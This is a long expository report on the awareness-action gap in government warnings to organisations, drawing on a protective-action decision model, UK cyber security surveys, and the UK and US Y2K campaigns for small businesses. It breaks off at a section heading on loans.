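# Government warnings to organisations about technical threats, from Y2K to advanced AI

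## How a warning leads an organisation to act, and how the effect is measured

Governments sometimes warn businesses, charities and public bodies about a technical threat before it has harmed most of them. In the late 1990s they warned about the year 2000 computer fault, or Y2K. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might read 2000 as 1900. In the following decade governments asked firms to plan for an influenza pandemic that could keep much of their staff at home. Governments have continued to warn about cyber attacks through the 2010s and 2020s, and in 2026 they began to warn firms about attackers who use advanced AI.

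These campaigns aim to change what organisations do. Depending on the threat, that may mean finding and fixing a fault (remediation), installing protections, or writing a business continuity plan, which sets out how to keep essential work going during a disruption. A campaign can make a threat widely known while most firms still do nothing about it. The awareness-action gap is the difference between the share of organisations that know of a threat and the share that act on it.

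### From warning to action

An organisation acts on a warning in seven steps. Someone there receives the message, understands it, believes it, judges that it applies to their organisation, learns what to do, finds the money and staff, and does the work. A failure at any step prevents the later ones, and the failures all look the same from outside.

The list adapts the model in *The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012), which draws on research into how people respond to hurricanes, floods, earthquakes and chemical accidents. In the model, a warning travels from a source, through a channel, to a receiver. Before receivers can evaluate the message, they have to receive it, pay attention to it and understand it. For example, a tornado warning broadcast on an English-language radio station missed the people of Saragosa, Texas, who listened to Spanish-language stations.

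What receivers decide next depends on how they see the threat, the protective actions available and the other parties involved. They consider how likely the threat is to hurt them, and how badly. They consider the protective actions, including whether these work and what they cost. They also consider the other parties, including whether the source knows its subject, whether they can trust it, and whose job protection is. With these views in mind, they ask whether the threat is real, whether they need protection from it, what they could do, which option is best, and whether they must act now. If an answer is unclear, they look for more information, and a vague warning can keep them looking until it is too late. Even people who have decided to act may face an obstacle, such as having no car in which to evacuate.

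Timing is a particular problem for warnings about slow threats. Lindell and Perry contrast a hurricane, which has an approximate landfall time, with an earthquake forecast that gives a 67% chance of a damaging shock within 30 years. Without a deadline, people tend to watch and wait, often until the disaster arrives. Y2K was unusually easy to warn about in this respect, because everybody knew the date.

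Some parts of the model have better evidence than others. Perceived risk usually predicts protective behaviour, but several studies found no relation, and Lindell and Perry conclude that other perceptions sometimes matter more. That counts against campaigns that focus only on making the threat vivid. The model is deliberately general about how people seek and check information, and a later framework, *From perception to action in public health emergencies*, adds a separate theory to cover it. Cost, effort and skill had only small and statistically insignificant effects on what households did. This finding probably does not apply to firms, because the studies mostly looked at cheap measures and replacing a company's computer systems is expensive.

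### When the receiver is a firm

A person who hears a siren at home usually has a say in whether to leave. In a sizeable firm, an IT manager who receives and understands a warning may still have to persuade directors who do not know the technical terms. The sequence then starts again, with the manager as the source of the warning.

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a yearly survey on cyber security. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 31% of businesses had a board member responsible for cyber security, as did 68% of large businesses (those with 250 or more employees). One interviewee at a medium-sized transport or storage firm wondered whether an older boss would understand the explanation and concluded, "Probably not."

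Next, the organisation needs money to act on the warning. A household can buy bottled water the afternoon it is warned, but a firm has usually committed most of its budget already and must weigh spending on protection against wages and stock. A small health and social care business told DSIT's interviewers that, in the current economy, it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers.

Many firms rely on suppliers to run the systems that a warning is about. When DSIT asked businesses where they had sought cyber security advice, 27% named an outside consultant or IT provider and 4% named any government or public body. The chief executive of one small business said that the IT provider had the final say, and the owner of a smaller one had asked their grandchildren for help. A government warning can therefore reach a firm without reaching the people who would do the work. The firm may also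 conclude that security is the supplier's responsibility. Lindell and Perry describe early earthquake research that similarly attributed low preparation to a belief that the federal government was responsible. Only 15% of businesses in DSIT's survey reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

Some differences between organisations and households can help organisations act on a warning. Larger firms employ people to assess risk, and their customers, insurers and regulators can insist on precautions, which a household's neighbours cannot do. The smallest firms are most like the households in the model, because one owner receives the warning, judges it and pays for the remedy. Most small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), usually defined as those with fewer than 250 employees, fall between the two.

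### The instruments

Governments have a range of instruments for moving organisations along these steps. In rough order of how hard they press on the receiver, they are:

- Advertising, such as the UK's Cyber Aware campaign, which offers security tips to individuals and small businesses. It mostly helps with the earliest steps.
- Open letters and public statements by ministers or officials. A letter can go to chief executives and skip the IT department. Like advertising, it is a general alert, a warning that goes to everyone, and its sender does not know which recipients have the problem.
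- Guidance and voluntary codes, which deal with what to do. The risk communication consultant Peter Sandman offered a useful refinement for Y2K. Sandman (1999), in *Y2K*, advised organisations to recommend one standard precaution, a stronger one for people who were really worried, and a minimum for those who thought the whole thing overblown.
- Certificates. Cyber Essentials, which the UK government backs, shows that an organisation has five basic security controls. It turns a vague duty to be secure into a finite list, and it gives customers something to ask for.
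- Direct notification, a message telling one named organisation about a specific weakness in its own systems. The recipient no longer has to guess whether the warning applies.
- Disclosure duties, which oblige organisations to report their preparations or their incidents to a regulator, to investors or to the public. Directors who must sign a statement have a reason to ask what is in it.
- Regulation, which requires the protective measure itself and punishes those who do without it.

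Regulation can bypass much of the model. Lindell and Perry accept that a source with enough power or credibility may get immediate compliance without explaining the threat or the alternatives. But penalties work only if somebody keeps checking, which they think is rarely feasible. A regulator can inspect a limited number of banks or power companies but not every small firm in a country, so governments rely heavily on expertise and trust to influence small firms.

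### An invented example

Suppose a government warns 1,000 firms about a fault in common accounting software. After six months, 95% of them know about it and 40% have fixed it. The losses might fall as follows.

| Step | Firms that get through | Firms lost at this step | Share getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the warning | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Understands it | 900 | 50 | 95% |
| Believes it | 850 | 50 | 94% |
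| Judges that it applies | 650 | 200 | 76% |
| Knows what to do | 560 | 90 | 86% |
| Finds money and staff | 450 | 110 | 80% |
| Does the work | 400 | 50 | 89% |

The gap between awareness and action is 55 percentage points, though no single step shows a very large loss. Six steps follow awareness, and an average of 87% of the organisations that reach each step get through it, which is enough to produce the gap.

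The table also shows where more effort would help. If a second round of advertising reached the remaining 50 firms, and they behaved like the others, about 21 more firms would fix the fault. If the government instead raised the share of firms that see the warning as their own problem from 76% to 90%, about 71 more would fix the fault.

Some firms may have been right not to act. If 150 of the 200 firms that judged the warning irrelevant do not use the software, the share that acted should be calculated from the other 850 firms, which gives 47%. Researchers who ask only "have you heard of it?" and "have you done anything?" cannot distinguish these 150 firms from complacent ones.

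### Why the effect is hard to measure

In DSIT's survey, 58% of businesses recognised at least one piece of government communication or guidance on cyber security from a list. Of these, 38% reported making at least one change as a result, and 46% said they had done nothing. This means about 22% of all businesses reported changing something after seeing government guidance.

Changing a survey question can affect the results. The 58% was up from 38% a year earlier, but in the meantime DSIT had added two newly launched codes of practice to the list, and 22% of businesses said they recognised one of them. A longer list gives businesses more chances to say yes. Recognition of the three older schemes also rose, so part of the increase is probably real.

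The survey also relies on firms' own accounts. In its technical report, DSIT accepts that organisations may give answers that flatter them, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part, though it has no direct evidence that this distorts the results. Interviewers completed 2,112 business interviews from 29,240 records, a response rate of 7%, or 13% after adjustment for unusable and ineligible records. The adjusted figure was 27% in the last survey before the COVID-19 pandemic. As DSIT points out, a low response rate does not prove bias, but it leaves room for it. DSIT weights the answers by size, sector and region, but this cannot correct for differences in how interested firms are in the subject.

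Sampling error adds a further uncertainty of about 2.6 percentage points either way for a result near 50%, and 3.8 for questions that interviewers put to only half the businesses. The Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, recommended in its *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) that DSIT state such margins more plainly. A two-point rise after a campaign is smaller than either margin, so it could be due to sampling error alone.

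A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who chose to join them rather than from what was done to them. It distorted the UK's official cyber surveys from 2012 to 2015, in which firms chose whether to fill in an online questionnaire and large businesses were over-represented. DSIT says those surveys cannot be compared with the current series.

The same effect can make a weak campaign look strong. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 firms ordered a free government guide, and that 140 of them (70%) fixed the fault, compared with 260 (32.5%) of the 800 that did not order it. Some of this gap could exist without the guide, because firms order guides to problems that they think they have. If all 200 came from the 650 that judged the warning relevant, the fair comparison is with the other 450 in that group, of which 58% acted. The guide's apparent effect then shrinks from 37.5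 percentage points to about 12, and even that may only mean that keener firms ordered the guide.

Sending a warning to a random half of firms and comparing the two halves would show whether it had an effect. National campaigns rarely allow this because they set out to reach everyone. Coffman (2002), in *Public Communication Campaign Evaluation*, a review for the Harvard Family Research Project, gives this as one reason campaigns are hard to evaluate; another is that nobody knows who saw which message, or how often. She lists outcomes in order from awareness through knowledge, attitudes, intentions and reported behaviour to actual behaviour, with outside influences growing stronger along the way. Awareness is the easiest for campaign managers to measure, and some instead count their own output, such as advertisements bought or brochures sent.

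Outside influences are especially hard to separate out when a campaign coincides with a major incident. DSIT carried out its latest survey between August and December 2025, after heavy news coverage of attacks on large retailers, and interviewees in organisations of every size brought up such attacks unprompted. Several linked them to new interest from the board. If precautions improve in such a year, any or all of the government's advertisements, the news coverage and the attacks themselves could be responsible. In *Public information campaigns as policy instruments*, Weiss and Tschirhart (1994) identified the difficulty of isolating a campaign's effect from competing influences.

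Some methods partly overcome the difficulty of measuring a warning's effect. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* collected data over five years to trace how individual organisations change, which a fresh sample each year cannot do. A government can also send letters in waves and compare firms that have received one with firms still waiting. Notifying organisations directly of a weakness suits experiments even better, because the sender knows who received the message and can sometimes check remotely whether the weakness is gone.

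Warning fatigue is a fall in attention or response caused by repeated warnings. It has several mechanisms, including the cry-wolf effect, in which people discount a new warning because no harm followed earlier ones. A falling response in the fifth year of a campaign does not by itself show fatigue, since many of the willing firms may have already acted.

Successful preparation can also hide the evidence of its effect, because it looks unnecessary once it has prevented the harm. This is called the preparedness paradox, and it is why people still disagree about the reason 1 January 2000 passed quietly. Day and Dennis, in *How firms can overcome the paradox of preparedness*, use a nearly identical phrase for a different problem, the tendency of organisations to do nothing about a credible warning when the timing and consequences of the threat are uncertain.

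## The United Kingdom's Y2K campaign for small businesses, 1997 to 2000

The Y2K problem arose because programmers stored years as two digits to save memory. Computers often subtract one date from another to find the time between them, and with two-digit years the result is wrong when the dates fall in different centuries. *Modernising Government in Action* (2000), the UK Government's report to Parliament on the British campaign and its lessons, gives an example from 1996, when a computer blocked the delivery of a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by date of 00. It read the year as 1900 and calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date.

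The problem could affect security systems, telephones and other equipment with built-in chips as well as office computers, according to *The Millennium Threat* (1999), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. Some systems would miss 29 February 2000, because 1900 had no leap day and 2000 did. A firm that had repaired all its own systems could still be in trouble if a supplier's computers failed. Repairs could also cause failures. In August 1999 London Electricity issued new keys to make prepayment meters safe for 2000, and the upgrade left about 2,000 customers without power for a few days.

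### A company between ministers and the IT trade

The government's first effort to warn businesses was small. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) gave £350,000 to Taskforce 2000, an industry initiative to raise awareness of the Y2K fault. The journalist Wallen reported that in spring 1997 the science and technology minister, Ian Taylor, said the fault would put some people out of business. According to Marketing Week's *Rapid action needed to kill off bug threat*, Taskforce 2000's director, Robin Guenier, asked in September 1997 for another £500,000 to reach decision-makers before the end of the year. Later that month ministers announced a new body, Action 2000.

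Action 2000 was a private company funded by government grants. Its chairman was Don Cruickshank, then head of the telecoms regulator Oftel. In March 1998 he appointed a managing director, Gwynneth Flower, who had run a training and enterprise council in London.

Ministers wanted small firms to see Action 2000 as independent of government, because they expected business people to listen more readily to someone with private-sector experience. They also wanted it to be independent of IT suppliers. Small firms had reason to discount warnings from companies that stood to profit from the repairs, so Action 2000 gave its advice for free.

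This approach relied on small firms trusting the source of the warning, which is one of the things that receivers weigh in Lindell and Perry's model. The UK Government later concluded that the approach had worked, and that small firms trusted Action 2000 for its independence while appreciating the public money behind it. However, the government was judging a body it had created, and its conclusion did not come from testing the same message under a minister's name. The arrangement also caused friction, because Action 2000's staff felt free to argue with ministers, and departments sometimes found this hard work.

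### Budget and advertising

In January 1998, ministers offered Action 2000 at most £1 million a year for three years, according to Hansard (1998), the official record of Parliament. They announced another £17 million at the end of March. A minister told Parliament that by December the DTI had provided £19.3 million, of which Action 2000 had spent about £9 million (Hansard, 1998). Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge of Y2K, later put the total grants at about £58.4 million (Hansard, 2000). The grants also paid for work on essential services such as power and water, so only part of the money went on persuading small firms.

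The campaign's planners disagreed about how much to frighten people. Guenier wanted advertising on the scale of the government's AIDS campaign, and Rob Wirszycz, who chaired the software industry's trade association, wanted to shock people as that campaign had. Ian Eddison, Action 2000's acting director, worried about how the general public would respond. The final message mixed alarm with reassurance. One leaflet had "Your business is in danger" in large yellow letters, according to the BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago*, but the campaign also told people that the worst outcome was some computers getting confused about the date.

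Advertising began in mid-July 1998. This was late by the timetable of Guenier, who had said that most companies would have to tackle the problem by the end of that year. Action 2000 had spent £3.76 million on the advertisements by the end of September, and the minister Barbara Roche gave a breakdown of the spending in Hansard (1998).

| Medium | Spending | Share of total | Estimated audience |
|---|---|---|---|
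| Television | £1.70m | 45% | 84.2% of ABC1 adults, 4.5 times each on average |
| National press | £1.22m | 32% | 96% of businesspeople responsible for 10 to 300 employees, 13 times each |
| Posters | £0.72m | 19% | 51.5% of ABC1 adults, 27 times each |
| Regional press | £0.12m | 3% | 6.4% of ABC1 adults, 2.6 times each |

Only the national press figure describes the people Action 2000 most needed to reach. If it is right, almost every manager in the target group had about 13 chances to see the message in eleven weeks. The figures estimate exposure, the first of the seven steps from warning to action, and do not show whether the managers thought the warning applied to them.

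Action 2000 also got a good deal of free publicity. Barclays put leaflets in the bank statements of more than 400,000 business customers, and NatWest printed a message on 300,000 statements and then wrote to 500,000 customers. Thames Water agreed to write to 170,000 customers. Action 2000 supplied the printed material, and the companies paid for the postage.

### Practical help

John Perkins of the National Computing Centre, who chaired an Action 2000 advisory group, said in January 1998 that awareness was "already high" and that the difficulty was getting companies to act. Much of the programme therefore dealt with what firms should do once they knew about the problem. From that month, they could call a telephone line, Actionline, or use a website to order an Action Pack of help sheets on topics including how to list and check equipment, question suppliers and plan for failures.

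The government also paid for training through its Bug Busters programme, which had a budget of £26 million and taught people from small firms to deal with the fault. Firms were slow to take up places when there was a nominal charge, so the government made the training free. The programme trained more than 44,000 people, at a cost of about £590 each if it spent the whole budget.

Action 2000 launched Pledge 2000 in July 1998 to ease legal worries about disclosing readiness. Lawyers had often advised firms to stay silent, which left their customers and suppliers unsure whether they were prepared. More than 6,500 organisations signed, promising to cooperate over the problem instead of going to court. In April 1999 Action 2000 and industry added a mentoring scheme, which ran over 500 free workshops where firms could learn from one another's experience.

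Action 2000 later noticed that firms in Devon and Cornwall, particularly hotels and caterers, were behind in their Y2K preparations, and sent a regional manager to work through local business groups and councils. According to Roche's figures in Hansard (1998), 47% of spending on the first poster campaign went to London and 0.9% to the South West. This difference probably doesn't fully explain the lag, since hotels and restaurants were behind nationally.

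The last general alert came in September 1999, when Action 2000 posted a "Last Chance" guide to every business with 1 to 249 staff, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1999). The guide went to more than 1.3 million firms.

### The gap between knowing and doing

When MPs asked in late 1997, before the campaign, how ready British businesses were, Roche said that the DTI had made no formal assessment and quoted an October survey by Sage, an accounting software company (Hansard, 1997). Sage had a commercial interest in the subject, but its figures already showed the pattern that occupied Action 2000 for the next two years. Nearly every business knew about the fault, but far fewer had set aside money for it.

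In March 1998 Action 2000 began its own surveys, which it called State of the Nation.

| Date | Survey | Firms | Awareness | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1997 | Sage | Businesses | 95% | 55% had completed an audit; 43% planned a budget for 1997–98 |
| March 1998 | State of the Nation | Businesses | – | Over 25% had taken no action |
| July 1998 (published) | State of the Nation | Mainly 1 to 500 staff | 100% | 29% had no formal Y2K programme |
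| June 1999 | State of the Nation | 10 to 249 staff | – | 65% on track |
| June 1999 | State of the Nation | 1 to 9 staff | – | 54% on track |
| August 1999 | State of the Nation | 10 to 249 staff | – | 73% on track |
| August 1999 | State of the Nation | Over 250 staff | – | 91% on track |
| October 1999 | State of the Nation | SMEs | – | 86% "on course/complete" |

Researchers measured action differently each time, so the figures for the awareness-action gap are not directly comparable. The gap was 40 percentage points in October 1997, measured by completed audits, and 29 in July 1998, measured by formal programmes. An audit is only the start of the work, and a firm could have completed one without having a formal programme, or the reverse. In September 1998 Action 2000 began using a new model to sort firms into levels of readiness. If awareness stayed at 100%, the gap was 14 points by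 October 1999. The 1999 surveys are the best guide to the trend because they use similar categories for firms of the same size.

Awareness was at 100% in October 1998, when Roche described the remaining problem as a "reality gap" between knowing of the fault and understanding what it could do to the business. In the results that Action 2000 published in August 1999, 36% of firms with 10 to 249 staff were still risking major disruption. Crisp reports in *Businesses warned 'woefully slow' progress is not good enough* that Action 2000 blamed a belief that the fault was purely an IT problem, or that somebody would find a single cure for it. Among firms that had done nothing, 64% thought they had plenty of time and 78% wanted to wait and see.

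Because the date was fixed, firms also knew how long they could put the work off. For some, waiting may have been reasonable. In Accountancy Age's *SMEs angry at Action 2000 'laggard' criticism*, the finance director of a manufacturer pointed out that big companies write their own software, which is harder to fix. Guenier said that most SMEs had one to three people and that upgrading their accounting software would cost only about £300. Such a firm could start in the autumn of 1999 and finish on time. Waiting was riskier for a manufacturer with date-sensitive machinery, but the surveys counted both kinds of firm as not having started.

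The same article described finance directors and business groups as angry at Action 2000 for calling small firms laggards. Government departments were also late. All had originally expected to finish work on their critical IT systems by the early 1999 target date, but the National Audit Office found that only 30% had done so by April. Action 2000's staff were frustrated too, and after the August results one official told Tech Monitor that "you can't make the horse drink".

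Firms were furthest behind on contingency planning. Crisp reported that four in five firms with 10 to 249 staff had no Y2K contingency plan, and neither did two-thirds of those with fewer than 10. A plan mattered more by then than it had a year earlier, because firms were running out of time to repair their systems, and their suppliers could still fail.

### What the 86% figure measured

The UK Government's report to Parliament overstated the October survey result in its chapter on small businesses, which said that 86% of SMEs had "achieved Year 2000 readiness". An appendix lists the same 86% under the survey's own category, "on course/complete", which included firms that still had work to do ten weeks before the deadline.

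The 86% figure also depends on which firms count as SMEs. The August 1999 survey did not cover firms with fewer than 10 staff, and Action 2000 saw the main economic risk in the 250,000 companies with 10 to 249. The 86% probably describes this group, since it continues the rise from 65% in June and 73% in August. But the "Last Chance" guide went to 1.3 million firms, so around a million of them had fewer than 10 staff. The latest figure for those firms was 54%, from June. If 86% of the larger firms and 54% of the smaller ones are counted, the share for all firms with 1 to 249 staff is about 60%. The true share in October was probably higher, because the smallest firms had had four more months to act.

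Many of the smallest firms may have had nothing to fix. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Year 2000 Problem, Australia, Jun 1999* (1999) reports that 44% of Australian businesses did not intend to do any Y2K work. These businesses typically had fewer than five employees and relied little on technology. If Britain was similar, a good part of the apparent gap among very small firms was not a failure to act.

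Action 2000 commissioned the surveys from independent researchers, who interviewed business leaders and the managers responsible for Y2K but did not test any computers. Managers had an obvious reason to say that everything was on course if their customers were also asking about their progress, or if they had misjudged the work.

The National Audit Office did not check the 86% figure either. Its report, published on 11 November 1999, used the August survey, in which 27% of firms with 10 to 249 staff had an identifiable risk and were not taking all the steps to deal with it. The office relied mainly on progress reports and surveys from Action 2000 and other public bodies. It concluded that small and medium-sized firms had responded less well than essential services, and was concerned that some would suffer failures.

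Taskforce 2000 disputed the claim in Action 2000's final results that 99% of the FTSE 500 and 93% of companies with over 250 staff were ready. According to Chase, in *We're ready for the millennium*, Taskforce 2000 said that the statistics did not support the conclusions and asked for the detailed figures. It was a rival that had received a small fraction of Action 2000's money, but its request was fair, since outsiders cannot judge a category such as "on course" without knowing what a firm had to do to be placed in it.

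Some evidence came from customers, whose inspections are a better check than a supplier's own account. Of the FTSE 500 companies in the survey, 66% had visited the sites of their key suppliers, and 19% of those that had done so found problems that needed fixing. This suggests that most key suppliers were in reasonable shape by the end of 1999, though the visits covered only businesses that mattered to a very large company.

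### Persuasion and pressure

The rise from 65% to 86% in four months is too large to be sampling error, but it is hard to tell how much of it was due to Action 2000, which was one of several influences on small firms at the time. The government's own report describes an imagined day in which a business person meets the Y2K message 13 times, including on the radio, on a poster, in a bank statement and in a call from a key customer with a questionnaire about readiness. A firm can ignore a poster without immediate consequences, but may lose an order if it ignores the customer.

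Large companies applied this pressure on a scale that the campaign's voluntary schemes could not match. The supermarket chain Sainsbury's evaluated 6,500 suppliers, about as many as the number of organisations that signed Pledge 2000 nationwide. The differences between sectors fit the idea that pressure from business customers mattered. Only 71% of small hotels and restaurants seemed ready in the final survey, according to The Independent's *With only 31 debugging days to the millennium*, and Cruickshank observed that such firms were not part of the supply chain. But hotels and restaurants differ from manufacturers in other ways, including how much they rely on computers, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Cruickshank also named construction as behind, at 88%, but that is above the 86% for all SMEs, so the two figures may cover different groups of firms.

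Action 2000 put stronger pressure on essential services such as power, water, hospitals and food. For each of 25 sectors, a regulator or other responsible body commissioned an independent assessment, and Action 2000 published the results as "traffic lights". Blue meant that assessors had found no risk of material disruption, amber meant that there was some risk but an agreed plan to deal with it, and red meant a severe risk that the sector might not fix in time. Action 2000 placed the ratings in national newspaper advertisements and told the organisations that it would name any that fell short, an approach the government described as a mixture of carrot and stick.

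The assessors looked at far more than the State of the Nation interviewers could. In the water industry, engineers visited sites, examined documents, questioned staff and watched tests. The whole industry was rated amber in October 1998 and blue by the following June. In July 1999 only 6% of English local authorities were blue and 93% were amber, but all were blue by October. The Independent reported that Guenier still called the traffic-light ratings "discredited" because the government had not released all the information behind them.

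By the end of November all 25 sectors were blue, while about one small firm in seven was still not "on course/complete". Publishing ratings probably contributed to the difference, because no organisation wanted to be the only one in its sector with a poor rating. But the essential services also had more staff, closer regulators and, in many cases, an earlier start, any of which could have got them ready sooner than small firms.

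Ministers considered legal pressure on ordinary companies and rejected it. The Conservative MP David Atkinson twice proposed a law that would have made firms disclose their readiness. In Hansard (1999), the minister Michael Wills said that such a law was unnecessary and warned against creating bureaucratic requirements for companies with limited resources. An accounting body issued guidance on disclosure for listed companies, which the Stock Exchange endorsed, but it had no legal force. The guidance did not cover most small firms, so the pressure on them to prepare came only from advice, customers and the approaching date.

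Persuasion may still have helped in those last months. The "Last Chance" guide came out between the August and October surveys, when the share of firms with 10 to 249 staff on track rose by 13 points, compared with 8 points between June and August. By September, a checklist would have been more useful than another advertisement to someone who had put the work off. However, the approaching deadline alone could have caused the faster rise, and big customers were also completing their own checks in those months.

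The evaluation of the later advertising cannot show whether it led businesses to repair their systems. The Cabinet Office spent £4.3 million on Action 2000's public awareness campaign in 1999–2000. According to a minister's account in Hansard (2000), officials judged its effect through monthly interviews with about 2,000 adults. The interviews measured whether people remembered the publicity, recognised the leaflets and had changed their attitudes to the fault, but included no question about whether a business had repaired its systems. Action 2000 sent the "Last Chance" guide to every small firm in the same month, so there was no group without it to compare with the firms that had read it.

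## The United States' Y2K campaign and the small firms that decided to wait

The United States left the job of persuading small firms to federal agencies, which worked under their own names and through their existing offices, whereas Britain gave it to a company separate from government. President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen to chair it. The White House enlisted the agencies as "sector coordinators", each of which would approach private organisations in its own policy area (Clinton White House, 1998).

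In April 1998 the Senate set up the Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, chaired by Robert Bennett of Utah. It held nine hearings that year. At the October hearing, on business, Bennett complained that the companies willing to testify were the ones that knew what they were doing, which made things look better than they were. *Small Businesses to Global Corporations* (1999), the record of that hearing, includes a survey of small firms that avoids this selection effect.

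### Rules for banks and listed companies

Congress started with the banks. In February and April 1997 Bennett and another senator, Alfonse D'Amato, wrote to the six federal agencies that supervise banks and similar institutions to ask how ready the agencies and the institutions were. The replies worried Bennett enough to hold a hearing that July, according to *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the special committee's report of early 1999. By the time of the report, regulators had rated 95% of banks, savings institutions and credit unions satisfactory.

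The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, relied on existing law requiring listed companies to inform investors, and its staff told companies that this law covered Y2K. The special committee described this approach as a blunt tool, and in March 1998 companies were still disclosing very little. Some left the subject out because they did not consider it a material threat. The SEC later took action against broker-dealers that failed to report their readiness, according to the committee's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

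Companies most often said they kept quiet because they feared lawsuits and losing competitive advantage. Congress responded with the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which became law on 19 October 1998 and gave basic legal protection to good-faith statements about Y2K. Britain's Pledge 2000 had tried to calm the same fear with a voluntary promise. The American law removed one reason for silence but did not require companies to disclose anything. In early 1999 the committee, which compared companies' self-reporting to students grading their own tests, still found disclosure poor.

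Nobody examined or rated small firms, and only about 40% of those that might have had the fault had done anything about it by the end of 1998. Compulsion probably explains part of the gap with the banks' 95%, but banks also had more money and technical staff and had started earlier. The two figures also aren't directly comparable, because the banks' figure is a regulator's judgement that may have meant "on schedule" rather than "finished", while small-firm owners reported their own progress and could count a free inspection as action.

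Hospitals and electric utilities were also regulated, yet only about half of the utilities had finished their repairs by December 1998, and 64% of hospitals, mostly smaller ones, had no plans to test theirs. Bank regulators had tracked this particular fault at one bank after another, which probably mattered more than how heavily banks were regulated in general.

Banks passed some of the pressure on to their loan customers. By October 1998 many were writing to them to ask about Y2K, and Bennett said that credit officers at one major bank expected to drop between 5% and 20% of customers over it. Harold Schild, who ran a dairy cooperative in Oregon with about 400 employees, told the senators that buyers regularly demanded proof of compliance and threatened to get their cheese elsewhere. His cooperative expected to spend more than $1 million. Schild thought that many other Oregon farm producers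 felt less pressure because they did not sell to the companies that demanded proof. Cruickshank gave a similar explanation for the slow progress of British hotels and restaurants.

### What the agencies offered small firms

The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that advises small firms and guarantees loans to them, summarised its advice in three steps: check your equipment, act now and stay informed. Its deputy administrator, Fred Hochberg, said the aim was to convey the seriousness of the problem "without creating undue panic". Between June and October 1998 the SBA distributed more than two million flyers through banks, utilities and newspapers, and the tax authority agreed to distribute another 6.5 million.

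The government had planned a Y2K Awareness Week for that October. Koskinen helped rename it Action Week, and Bennett approved because he thought it was too late to deal only with awareness. Federal field offices hosted hundreds of events, and the special committee listed 3,100 agricultural extension offices and 1,350 social security offices among the participants. A second Action Week followed in March 1999. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Kit Helps Small Businesses Get a Jump on Y2K Bug* describes the free "Jumpstart Kit" of software and checklists and the telephone help centre that accompanied it.

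William Dennis, a researcher at the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), the country's largest small-business organisation, doubted that federal messages would influence owners much. He told the senators that, apart from fixing its own computers, the government's main job was to be the "village nag", and that it had to nag the right people. He pointed to research that the SBA itself had sponsored in 1994, though he could find no evidence that more than a handful of people had ever read it. The study found that small-business owners did not consider government particularly credible, but did trust trade associations in their own industry and the people they did business with. Trade associations also knew what equipment their members used.

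Some of the most practical help came from the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federally funded network of advisers. Rod Rodrigue, who ran it in Maine, decided to contact all of the state's roughly 2,500 manufacturers and expected 500 to 600 to need help. He found that owners stopped being apathetic once they had listed their own equipment, and that the hardest part was getting from awareness to repair. By October 1998 his staff had dealt with about 50 firms. Without more money, he expected to reach only 100 to 120, about a fifth of those he thought would need help.

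### Counting the firms that acted

NFIB's surveys are the best evidence on what small firms did. For the earliest, funded by the bank Wells Fargo, the Gallup Organization interviewed 500 owners of firms with 1 to 99 employees in late April 1998. Half of the owners had fewer than 10 employees, and the answers were weighted to represent all firms of that size. Of these owners, 82%, or the equivalent of about 4.75 million firms, had computers or other devices that might contain the fault, and 81% were aware of the problem. Of the aware owners, 23% had acted and another 27% planned to. Those who had acted made up 19% of all small employers, so the awareness-action gap was 62 percentage points.

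Dennis correctly expected the next survey, in the autumn, to look better, because small firms tend to leave a problem until it is close. According to Bankers' Hotline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* (1999), 40% of employers with possible exposure had taken action, 19% planned to, almost a third had no plans and 5% had not heard of the problem. ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* reported that almost two million had acted, about 900,000 of them in 1998.

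The last survey, in October 1999, was more discouraging. The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* (1999) reported that more than half of small businesses with Y2K exposure, as many as 1.5 million, planned to ignore the threat. It said the number had risen since April, apparently because many owners had abandoned earlier plans.

These percentages have different bases, so the table converts them into numbers of firms. The April 1998 column covers all 5.8 million small employers, including about a million with no exposure, while the late 1998 column covers only the 4.75 million exposed firms.

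| | April 1998 | Late 1998 | October 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had acted | 1.1 million | 1.9 million | – |
| Planned to act | 1.3 million | 0.9 million | – |
| Aware, no plans | 2.3 million | About 1.5 million | Up to 1.5 million |
| Unaware | 1.1 million | 0.2 million | – |

The 1998 surveys are consistent with one another. The number of firms that had acted rose by 0.8 or 0.9 million, which matches ESJ's figure for the year. Action Week may have helped, but Dennis had predicted an improvement before the week began, and no survey compared firms that attended an event with firms that did not.

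The October 1999 report's figures are inconsistent if 4.75 million firms were exposed, because 1.5 million is 32% of that number, not more than half. "More than half" would be right if it referred to exposed firms that had not yet acted. There were about 2.8 million of those at the end of 1998, and 1.5 million is 54% of them. On this reading, about a third of exposed firms intended to do nothing both in late 1998 and a year later. NFIB may instead have lowered its estimate of how many firms were exposed. Either way, the figure does not mean that most of the 4.75 million had decided to do nothing.

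Other surveys were more optimistic, partly because of the firms they covered. CNNfn's *Small biz not bugged by Y2K* (1999) reports that most of the more than 400 executives surveyed by the bank KeyCorp in September and October 1999 said they were ready, but their firms had annual sales of $1 million to $5 million, which left out the smallest employers. Sage, whose British survey Roche had quoted in 1997, found that 55% of American firms had fixed the problem and 38% were working on it, according to Nevada Business' *Small business picture not as dire big business picture not as clear* (1999). But Sage sold software, and it had questioned people in charge of information technology, a post that many small firms do not have. Washington State University (1999) surveyed 805 small and midsize businesses in its state and found that 52% were taking measures, though its researchers were unsure whether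 this was good news.

### The loans that few firms took

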